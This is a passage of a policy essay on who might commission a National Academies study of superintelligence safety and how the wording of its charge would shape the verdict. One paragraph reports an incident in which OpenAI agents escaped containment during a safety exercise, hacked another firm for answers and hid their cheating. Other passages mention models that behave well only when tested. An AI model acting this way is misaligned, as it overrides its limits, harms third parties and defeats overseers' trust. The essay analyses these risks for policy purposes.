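The charge covered productivity, job stability, equity and income inequality. Within those limits, one of the committee's three scenarios came close to superintelligence. In it, AI outcompetes humans "across nearly all domains", according to the National Academies summary. The committee thought this unlikely in the near future because of AI's limitations, demographic trends and the new kinds of work that might emerge. The first reason has since weakened. In 2024 the committee could point to chatbots that failed to reason correctly from given facts, but the Academies' 2026 cybersecurity publication describes systems with advanced reasoning that carry out multi-step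 tasks with growing autonomy.

The committee's charge was about the workforce, so it treated the prospect of machines that could do nearly everything better than people as a problem of wages and income. Such machines would sharply reduce the value of human labor, and governments would have to find another way to distribute income. The committee had no mandate to consider whether people could still direct or switch off the machines. It mentioned safety and national security mainly as concerns that could affect how quickly AI changed the workforce.

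### Cybersecurity: three authors and a private gift

In June 2026 the Academies published a rapid expert consultation, a short review of a narrow topic by a few specialists. The institution reviews it before release, but unlike a consensus study, it represents only its authors' views. It cannot contain policy recommendations.

No agency or legislator seems to have asked for *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). It was written under the Academies' own program for responding quickly to new problems, and the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund helped pay for it. The charge cites only "growing interest" in the subject. The Academies therefore probably chose the question themselves, as they did for greenhouse gases in 2025.

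The authors concluded that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because it reduces the time and skill an attack requires. Defenders might gain the advantage later if governments and companies invested enough. Limiting access to the most advanced models could help, but probably not for long, because the technology spreads too quickly. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes England, a former Microsoft engineer, who called the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic".

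The charge ruled out "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice", an even broader restriction than the one on the work study. The resulting document still said that the level of cybersecurity across society "must rise". As with the work report, the restriction made the advice less specific but did not eliminate it.

The charge covered how people could use AI to attack and defend computers, and how attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI. It did not cover what would happen if an AI system broke into computers against its operators' wishes. It did mention AI's capacity for deception, but as something attackers could use to exploit human mistakes.

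The National Academies text warns that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behavior, and that even experts cannot always predict or explain what it will do. It also notes that errors can spread through automated work as systems act more independently. These are reasons to doubt that people can control a far more capable system, but the text discusses them as computer security problems and does not take up the question of control.

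### Evasion of human control

The 2023 order defined a class of powerful general models by the serious risks they could pose. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order referred part of the weapons risk to the Academies, and the Academies took up cyberattacks on their own in 2026. As of 24 September 2026, their published account of their AI work included no study of loss of control.

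One likely reason is that the first two dangers fit existing fields and agencies. The biology committee could start from the Academies' 2018 framework, and the cybersecurity paper drew on two Academies studies from 2025. Both charges also involved a human attacker, the kind of threat defense and security officials already deal with. A study of control would have to consider a system that nobody had told to do harm, and no federal agency is as obvious a customer for it as the Defense Department was for biosecurity.

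The Academies do not appear to have ruled the subject out. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said in Kearney's article that they were "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can develop and use AI safely. This general statement of interest doesn't commit them to any particular question.

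## Who would write the charge for a study of superintelligence safety?

One well-known proposal depends on the question of control that the Academies' AI studies have left out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. The context printed with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

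The signers were unusually varied. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, political strategist Steve Bannon and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

But the Statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how broad that consensus would have to be, or who would ask them. Virginia's 1982 uranium ban was easier to apply, because anyone could check whether the state had written its regulations.

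In an Academies consensus study, "consensus" means only that the committee's members agree on a text. They could all agree that the evidence is insufficient, in which case the ban would stay. A committee is also too small to measure opinion in a whole field. If 30% of the relevant scientists thought superintelligence could not be built safely, a committee of 15 drawn at random would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7^15). If only 10% thought so, the chance would still be about 79%. The Academies choose members for balance, which makes a doubter even more likely. A survey would therefore better measure how broad the agreement is, while a committee would better judge whether the reasons for it are sound. Polls and elections would measure public support.

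### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so it would not require anyone to certify that superintelligence had become safe. But someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, and that is also partly a scientific question.

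The definition seems to have changed in the three weeks before the bill appeared. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill itself covers a system that beats human performance in *most* domains or tasks. On a test of 100 kinds of mental work, a system that equaled people on 40 and trailed on the rest might have fallen under the early wording, but it would not fall under the later one.

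A second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it does badly at other things. Casar also told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to help people design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Experts would have to decide how much deception counts, because current models already deceive people in some tests.

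The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board to give it "independent scientific and technical advice". The sponsors' summary assigns no role to the National Academies. The department would presumably choose most of the board's questions, and it would have an interest in the answers because it would have to supervise the destruction of any system ruled superintelligent. The general rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act would apply to the board unless the bill exempts it. Those rules give an agency more control over its advisers than Section 15 allows over an Academies committee.

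Sanders had used the Statement's test earlier in the year as an argument for a moratorium, not as the condition for ending it. A March draft of a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, posted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes the test among its findings, which give Congress's reasons for acting. Under the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passes AI legislation that expressly ends it. The proposals therefore leave the decision to different people.

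| Proposal | What it would stop | When the restriction would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | New and upgraded AI data centers | When Congress passes a law ending it | Congress |
| Sanders and Casar ban, September 2026 | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals it | Congress |
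| Sanders and Casar pause, same bill | Development of advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | When the new department has its staff and has set clear rules | The new department |

The September bill has little chance of passing soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

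### The candidates

Even without a ban, someone could commission a study of whether superintelligence can be built safely. Those who might write its charge have different legal tools and face different problems.

| Who would ask | Legal instrument | Money | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | A law telling an agency to hire the Academies | An appropriation, such as the $1.3 million for the alcohol study | Republican lawmakers who want to end the Academies' federal funding |
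| A federal agency | A contract, with no need for rival bids | The agency's budget | The president's threat to bar the Academies from federal contracts |
| An AI company | A contract or gift, possibly through a university | Company funds | A direct financial stake in the answer |
| A foundation or campaign group | A grant | Its own funds | The Academies' rule about advocates |
| The Academies | Approval by their own governing bodies | Endowment | Fewer staff, and fear of losing more federal money |

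### Congress

A law is the strongest way to commission a study because it can set the questions, order an agency to pay and require the government to follow the answer, as the 1992 law on Yucca Mountain did. Congress requested the two recent nuclear war studies and the AI jobs study in defense acts, large bills that pass nearly every year. It could request a superintelligence study the same way, without the votes that a ban would need.

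Disagreement in Congress about the answer could be useful, because supporters of a ban and supporters of faster development would both have to accept the wording, and neither side could easily build its conclusion into the question. But they might agree on vague wording and leave the agency and the Academies' staff to narrow it. That happened with the alcohol and jobs studies, whose charges omitted the recommendations Congress had asked for.

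Lawmakers have so far preferred to propose new government bodies. In June 2026 a House member introduced a bill to create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill. A new department takes years to build, while an Academies study would need only a paragraph in a bill and about one or two million dollars.

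### Energy, Defense, Commerce and the White House

The most developed proposal for an agency is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would have the energy secretary set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the program would have to begin within 90 days of enactment. It would test advanced AI systems, including by trying to break their safeguards, and develop ways to contain them. It would also help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and of losing human oversight.

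Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation on how to oversee advanced AI, and update it every year. The program would have to consider options as drastic as nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley's bill defines superintelligence as AI that combines superhuman performance across domains, long periods of autonomous operation, and the potential to modify itself to get around human control. A system that outperformed everyone but could not modify itself might be superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill but not under Hawley's. The bills would also cover different existing systems, because Hawley's threshold for advanced AI is 10^26 training operations, ten times the other bill's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the Sanders and Casar bill's pause but outside Hawley's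 testing program.

S. 2938 would give the Energy Department the power to demand evidence. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) when the secretary asked. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. An Academies committee can only ask for evidence, and the anthrax committee's difficulties with the FBI show how slowly an organization may respond when the subject embarrasses it.

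The department would be a less independent author of the charge because it would also be running the tests, recommending the rules and probably asking for money to continue. The Academies have also urged it to develop its own large AI models, which could give it an interest in a favorable answer. The best arrangement might be for the department to collect evidence under the law and for an outside committee to judge it. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill calls for independent assessments "to the extent feasible", which would leave room for this arrangement.

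The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists two cosponsors, a Democrat and a Republican.

The Defense Department paid for most of the Academies' biology study and could pay for one on superintelligence safety too. A July 2025 bill would have the department establish a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 2604*, 2025). A defense sponsor could supply classified evidence, but it would probably ask mainly about enemies and military advantage, and the public might see only a summary of the answer.

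A charge from the Commerce Department to study "the safety of superintelligence" could produce a report about ordinary AI products unless the charge defined the term. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The department's standards agency, NIST, appears to have adopted similar language. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST web page last changed eight days after the speech, describes general work on testing, guidelines and standards.

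The White House science office could request a study itself, or the president could order an agency to hire the Academies, as in 2023. Roll Call quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science office would be more likely to ask how the country can build superintelligence first than whether anyone can build it safely. His threat to cut the Academies off from federal contracts also makes a request from any agency unlikely for now.

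### AI companies

Several leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence, so they have the largest financial stake in the verdict. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would halt or delay work if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point. Casar objected that no other industry works this way.

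The companies' interests are more complicated than those of a mining firm with one deposit. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more government oversight. Some employees want more. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thought the current course would most likely lead to a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. A company might also welcome a strict verdict if it expected the resulting rules to hurt its competitors more.

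As in Virginia, company funding would not necessarily determine what a committee finds, but it would give critics an easy reason to dismiss a favorable report. The companies would be more useful as sources of evidence, because they hold the test results, internal models and incident records that a committee would most want to see. Whoever writes the charge should get written promises of access before the study begins. Otherwise, a company can wait to learn which way the committee is leaning before it decides what to disclose.

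### Foundations and campaign groups

A private donor could pay for the study without waiting for a law or an agency. A family's charitable fund helped pay for the Academies' 2026 paper on AI and cybersecurity, so private funding in this field has a precedent.

The Future of Life Institute would be a poor sponsor because it organized the call for a ban. Its wording might be fair, but opponents would say that it had written both the condition for lifting the ban and the question used to judge whether that condition had been met. Groups with milder positions have a similar problem. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill and called for "a more measured approach", but its chief executive has campaigned for an enforceable deal between the United States and China.

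One remedy is for opponents, for example a company and a campaign group, to pay into a fund managed by a foundation with no position on a ban, and for that foundation alone to sign the contract. This would be safer than having the opponents sponsor the study jointly, because joint sponsors could each veto a question that became important after the study began.

### Would the Academies accept the question?

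The National Academies could write the charge themselves and pay for the study, as they did for greenhouse gases. Their own rules would apply whoever wrote it. They say they will not undertake work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", but say only that they "will avoid" projects that require value judgments and sponsors that people may view as advocates. Weak evidence is therefore a reason to refuse, while the other two problems leave some discretion.

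The case for refusing is strong. Nobody has built a system that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so nobody has data on how one behaves. Results from weaker systems may not carry over, since a more capable system might find ways around safeguards that had always worked. "Safely" also involves a value judgment. Two members could agree that the chance of a catastrophe was 1% and still disagree about whether that was safe enough, because one cared more about the diseases that superintelligence might cure. An early report could also do damage if politicians treated a guess by 15 experts as settled science.

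One argument for accepting such a study is the Academies' own record. The vaccine committee found the evidence inadequate for most of the harms it studied, and the Academies published the report anyway. They have also accepted studies of nuclear war and of nuclear waste a million years from now. Evidence too weak to support a firm verdict can still be well worth reviewing, and nobody can be sure how weak it is without reviewing it.

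A committee would also have more to review now than a few years ago. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another firm to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were breaking their instructions. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A committee could study why the containment failed and whether the same weakness would matter more in a stronger system, although the incident does not show how a superintelligence would behave.

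The value judgment is easier to separate from the rest. The arsenic committee estimated cancer risks and left the legal limit to EPA, and the Yucca Mountain committee left the acceptable level of risk to policy makers. A committee on superintelligence could likewise estimate risks, or explain why it cannot, and let others decide how much to accept.

The Academies would probably refuse to say whether superintelligence will be safe but could accept a study of the evidence and the methods for controlling advanced AI. That would be a sensible compromise, but it might not satisfy the Statement's condition that scientists agree on safety itself. Anyone who wants to use the report as a test for lifting a ban would need to notice this difference before the contract is signed.

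A self-initiated study would have more trouble meeting the rule that someone must be able to act on the advice. EPA was about to make a decision when the Academies studied greenhouse gases, but no federal official currently has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence. If the Sanders and Casar bill passed, the new department would have decisions to make, and the Academies would have a much clearer audience for their advice.

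The rule about advocates would probably exclude the Future of Life Institute, and perhaps companies that promote superintelligence. But the Academies also promise to support the federal government as its priorities change, so they could presumably accept a federal agency as a sponsor under a president who wants to win a race to build the technology. Elected officials have a public mandate that campaign groups lack, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. But an agency can slant a question as easily as a campaign group can, so the Academies would do better to judge the proposed wording as strictly as they judge the sponsor.

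### Two international alternatives

Two international efforts already review evidence on AI risks, and no single sponsor writes their questions. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Britain supplies its secretariat, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

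| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
| Main limit | Only the non-military domain | Only general-purpose AI |
| Policy advice | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | No policy recommendations |
| Who does the work | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Experts under the chair, with advisers nominated by governments and international bodies |

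The UN panel could examine whether people can control superintelligence, since loss of control is one of AI's possible risks, but it could not tell governments to keep or lift a ban. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, a limit that would matter most if armed forces built or used superintelligence. A report that left them out could miss the developers with the strongest reasons to accept danger in exchange for speed. Changing the mandate would require another General Assembly decision, which governments that want military AI left alone could resist.

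The International AI Safety Report is closer to what the Statement requires, because it already covers loss of control. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed widely. Some thought loss of control implausible, some likely, and others less likely but serious enough to deserve attention. That is evidence that there was no consensus on safety at the time. However, the governments behind the report did not ask for a yes or no answer, and critics could object that Bengio supports the Statement's ban. The Academies accept members with strong opinions if others balance them, but they would probably hesitate to appoint one as chair.

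Neither body could easily replace an Academies study in American politics. An agency can choose to follow an international report, but Trump's remarks to the United Nations suggest that his administration would resist any finding that seemed to call for international control.

A ban covering several countries would raise the opposite difficulty. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the United States seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for inspections and safety standards agreed with China. China would have little reason to let a committee of a US institution, chartered by Congress and dependent on federal money, decide when such an agreement should end. Negotiators from both countries would have to agree on the study's question and its experts, and both governments would probably find an international panel easier to accept.

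## How would the wording of that charge change the answer?

Whoever writes a charge can change the verdict without changing the experts or the evidence. Suppose the Academies appoint twelve experts to study one defined system, an AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Each member estimates the chance that it will escape human control within ten years of release. Four say 0.1%, four say 2% and four say 20%. The median is 2%, but the mean is about 7.4% because the four highest estimates raise it.

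"Escape" here means loss of control, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as the system coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

Real AI researchers disagree even more. In a 2023 survey, they estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

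### Four charges for the same twelve people

The headlines in this table are invented too.

| Charge | What the committee could properly say | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that such systems will escape control? | No direct evidence, since nobody has built one. No member thinks escape more likely than not | "No evidence AI will escape, panel finds" |
| Do experts broadly agree that the risk is below 1%? | No. Only four of the twelve think so | "Experts can't agree that superintelligence is safe" |
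| Are the developers' safety arguments sound? | It depends on the arguments, whatever the members think of the risk | "Panel faults AI companies' safety claims", or "Panel backs AI companies on safety" |
| What evidence would show the risk to be below 1%? | A list of tests and results, with no verdict on the present risk | "Scientists set tests for superintelligence" |

The first answer depends on the word "will". Even a member who sees a 20% chance of losing control of the system expects it to stay under control, so all twelve members can sign that answer. If the charge said "could", the committee could cite weaker systems that have already broken out of tests, and all twelve could sign a "yes". Many readers of the first headline would take "no evidence" to mean "little risk", but the four most worried members do not believe the risk is small.

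The wording of the second charge is not neutral, as reversing it shows. The question would then be whether experts broadly agree that the risk is *at least* 1%. Eight of the twelve think it is, but if "broadly" means three quarters, the answer is again no. Supporters of a ban would prefer the original wording and opponents the reversed one, because a "no" would then help their side. The Future of Life Institute's condition for lifting a ban resembles the original wording, so disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place.

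Under the third charge, the members' risk estimates hardly affect the verdict. Suppose a developer argues that its system is safe because it obeyed every instruction in the laboratory. Members who put the risk at 0.1% may have other reasons for confidence and still reject this argument, because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. All twelve members could therefore sign a harsh review while their risk estimates differed 200-fold. A developer that claimed only that the risk was below 25% would find the members much easier to convince, since they all believe that already.

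The fourth charge lets the committee work out how strong the new evidence must be. A 20% chance of escape means odds of 1 to 4, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. To move from 20% to 1%, a member needs evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the system will stay under control as if it will escape (99 ÷ 4 ≈ 25). For a member who starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, that ratio only needs to be about 2.

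Suppose every controllable system passes a certain test. One pass would satisfy the most worried members only if no more than about 4% of uncontrollable systems passed too. If half of uncontrollable systems could pass by hiding their intentions, one pass would lower a 20% estimate that a system is uncontrollable to only about 11%. Repeating the test would add little if the same trick worked every time.

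The fourth charge would probably be the most useful to engineers, and members could answer it without agreeing on the present risk. But it would disappoint anyone who needs to decide now. A sponsor could also use it to postpone a verdict, or choose a threshold so low that no realistic test could meet it.

### One number or twelve

If the charge requires a single figure, the committee has to decide how to combine the estimates. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls two methods by far the most studied. Linear pooling takes the ordinary mean, which is 7.4% here. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. The odds here are 1 to 999, 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

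If the charge asked whether the risk was below 5%, the ordinary mean would give "no" and the logarithmic method "yes". Neither method is always right, because a few high estimates can dominate the ordinary mean, and a single estimate near zero can pull down the result of the logarithmic method.

All twelve members could sign a sentence calling escape "unlikely" despite disagreeing about how likely it is, and a newspaper could report that experts agreed. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists the inadequacy of purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty among the main issues in using expert judgment. A charge that requires numerical estimates would prevent this particular false consensus.

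The safest course is to publish the full range of judgments. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that widely differing judgments may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to examine the effect of each separately. Journalists may still pick one number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines reduced the 2023 survey to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

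Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the large effects of wording in their survey suggest that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples.

An open question gives yet another impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk when they were free to name what worried them most about AI. This does not contradict the 2023 survey, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse that is already happening. But a sponsor could quote either result as what "scientists think".

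### Terms the drafter must fix

Experts need a well-defined question before they give probabilities. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety reviews, requires one. Several terms in a charge about superintelligence could each change the answer.

The definition of "superintelligence" could change the answer. The early summary of the Sanders and Casar bill covered AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. If the members who said 2% would say 0.5% for such a system, eight of the twelve would put the risk below 1%, instead of four. The summary's other test, whether a system could disempower humanity, would raise the estimates, because the committee would be judging the safety of systems that the charge had already defined as dangerous.

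To define "safely," a charge must specify both a kind of harm and a tolerable chance of it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over five years. Their examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are very different events, since a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in such definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line they used for comparison.

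The tolerable chance matters just as much. In the invented committee, nobody would call the system safe if the limit were 0.05%, but four members would at 1%, eight at 5% and all twelve at 25%.

The time horizon can have the same effect. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 2% chance over ten years is about 0.2% over one year and 10% over 50 years. A 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% over one year and 67% over 50 years. But the yearly risk might not be constant, because most of the danger could come soon after release or only once people depend on the system. The charge should therefore set the horizon and let the committee judge how the risk varies within it.

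A charge about losing control also leaves out people who use an obedient system to do harm. Suppose every member sees a separate 3% chance of catastrophic misuse. If the charge covers both dangers, nobody can put the total below 1%. Saeri and colleagues faced a similar overlap. One of their categories covered people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and another covered dangerous capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, accident or a system's own aims. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

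"Control" is ambiguous too. The Singapore document counts passively ceding control as a loss of control, so a company's gradual handover of decisions to an AI could qualify even if the AI never resisted anyone. Members who count only cases where an AI resists its operators would give lower estimates than members who also count gradual handovers.

| Version of the question | Members who put the risk below the limit |
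|---|---|
| Escape within ten years, limit of 1% | 4 of 12 |
| Same, for a less capable system | 8 of 12 |
| Escape within ten years, limit of 5% | 8 of 12 |
| Escape within one year, limit of 1% | 8 of 12 |
| Escape or catastrophic misuse within ten years, limit of 1% | 0 of 12 |

The comparator is the hardest term to write fairly. Suppose a committee member estimates a 2% chance that the system will escape. Compared with no development by anyone, building it adds two percentage points of risk. Now suppose a less careful rival would otherwise build a system with a 4% risk. If building first stops the rival, it cuts the risk in half. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the chance that at least one of the two systems escapes rises to about 5.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.96, if the risks are independent), which is worse than the 4% from the rival alone. The answer to a charge that specifies "compared with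 development by a rival" therefore depends on an unstated political judgment about whether building first would stop the rival. The committee should have to give both results.

The assumed safeguards are another kind of comparator. When Saeri and colleagues told experts to assume business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When the experts assumed practical safeguards instead, only five risks stayed above 10%.

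According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), organizers of an event at Harvard adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word is one possible reason for the difference. Others are that the audience had chosen to attend, the answer format differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

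Finally, the charge must either allow or forbid recommendations. Forbidding them could make agreement harder here. The members differ widely about the risk, yet all twelve might agree that nobody should release the system before outsiders have tested it. Those who put the risk at 0.1% could see the tests as a small burden for the protection they give. If the charge forbids recommendations, the report will include the members' disagreement but omit the advice they share.

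If the charge allows recommendations, the committee must explain what they are based on. The National Academies tell reviewers that a report should acknowledge any conclusion or recommendation based mainly on value judgments or the committee's collective opinion, and give adequate reasons for it. That rule would apply to almost any estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

### The Academies' own advice on framing

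The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) advised government agencies on how to frame risk questions. It said that an assessment must get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning analysis of the questions people need answered to make a decision. It also said that people with a stake in the decision should help formulate the problem from the start, and that an organization that wants to limit participation should have to justify doing so.

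One of the committee's examples is Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor industrial city with two oil refineries and a trash incinerator. When a company proposed a plant there to clean contaminated soil, the state planned to estimate the extra risk from the plant. Residents' representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution. EPA's regional office agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole, including how the hazards might interact. A small added risk might be acceptable by itself but not for people already ill from other exposures.

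The wording of a charge can also leave out a good alternative. The National Academies criticized 1970s comparisons of coal and nuclear power that never considered slowing growth in electricity demand. A study of superintelligence that compared only ways to build it could make the same mistake. More specialized AI might provide many of the same medical and scientific benefits with less danger, but a committee could not examine that possibility if the charge covered only superintelligence.

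The National Academies' later report *Science and Decisions* (2009) centered its advice on this point about alternatives. It recommended that EPA plan each assessment with decision makers and affected groups, then write down what the assessment would include and exclude. In one EPA exercise, an early review of the plan showed that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary.

Assessors traditionally begin by asking how likely and how serious a harm is. The main change the National Research Council committee proposed was to begin instead with what people could do about the harm, usually including doing nothing, and then assess the risk under each option.

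For superintelligence, the options might be to let companies proceed, license them, pause the work or ban it. Suppose all twelve members think that licensing would halve the risk. Their estimates would fall to 0.05%, 1% and 10%, so they would still disagree about the danger but agree that licensing was safer than doing nothing. A charge to compare options could bring out that agreement, which a charge to estimate only the size of the risk would hide.

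Both committees wrote mainly about environmental hazards, for which agencies often have measurements and established methods, but their advice on drafting does not depend on such data. The Academies fall short of that advice by drafting statements of task privately with sponsors.

### Remedies and what they cost

The Academies could post a draft charge for public comment, as they already do with the names of proposed committee members. Virginia's legislators amended the charge for their uranium study at a public meeting, adding a task on comparable sites that proved useful. Commenters on a superintelligence charge might notice a missing point of comparison or a definition that assumes the answer.

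The drawback is mainly the time it takes. The National Academies concede in *Understanding Risk* that wider participation can bring expense, confusion and deliberate delay, and that some groups need money or technical help to take part. They answer with the carpenter's adage "measure twice, cut once", because a study of the wrong question often leads to lawsuits and repeat work. That argument is persuasive for a decision this large, but the comment period should still have a fixed end, because delay favors the developers if work is continuing and the supporters of a pause if it has stopped.

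Having several sponsors helps only if they disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported complaints about funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on catastrophic AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to be written from that perspective. Adding a second funder with similar views does not address this complaint.

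Having opposing sponsors write the charge together would address this problem better, but they might take months to agree, and each could veto later changes. Funders who are kept out of the analysis can still help shape the question. For example, a bank that paid for Saeri and colleagues' study reviewed its design, openly and probably harmlessly, but did not influence the data or the findings.

Paired charges probably offer the most benefit for the effort. One committee would answer both "Has anyone shown that the risk is below 1%?" and "Has anyone shown that it is above 1%?" In the invented example, the answer to both is no. A sponsor could no longer present a failure to prove danger as proof of safety, or the reverse. The committee would need more time. Partisans could still quote half the result, so the charge should require the summary to give both answers in the same sentence.

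Drafters could test for framing effects before they settle the wording. Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. One mentioned AI advances in general, another mentioned human inability to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Across these and a related question, the share of people who saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome ranged from 38% to 51%. Drafters could run a similar test on a few hundred researchers, but twelve committee members are too few.

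A stated standard of proof would prevent arguments about what "broadly agree" means. For example, the charge might require at least nine of the twelve members to put the risk below 1% before the committee could report broad agreement. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a sponsor could set it to produce a preferred answer. It would also determine who bears the burden of proof, so elected officials should choose it openly, before anyone knows the estimates. Members might still adjust their estimates once they knew the threshold. Publishing the estimates without names would reduce the pressure on members but make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a careless guess.

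A charge that combined these remedies might read: "Estimate the chance that the defined system escapes human control within one year and within ten, compared with no development and with development by a rival. Estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse separately. Publish every member's estimate, without names. State whether at least nine members put the ten-year risk of escape below 1%, and whether at least nine put it above. Describe the evidence that would change these estimates." The twelve experts would report how widely they were split and what tests might bring them closer, and an accurate headline would be "Experts divided over superintelligence risk".
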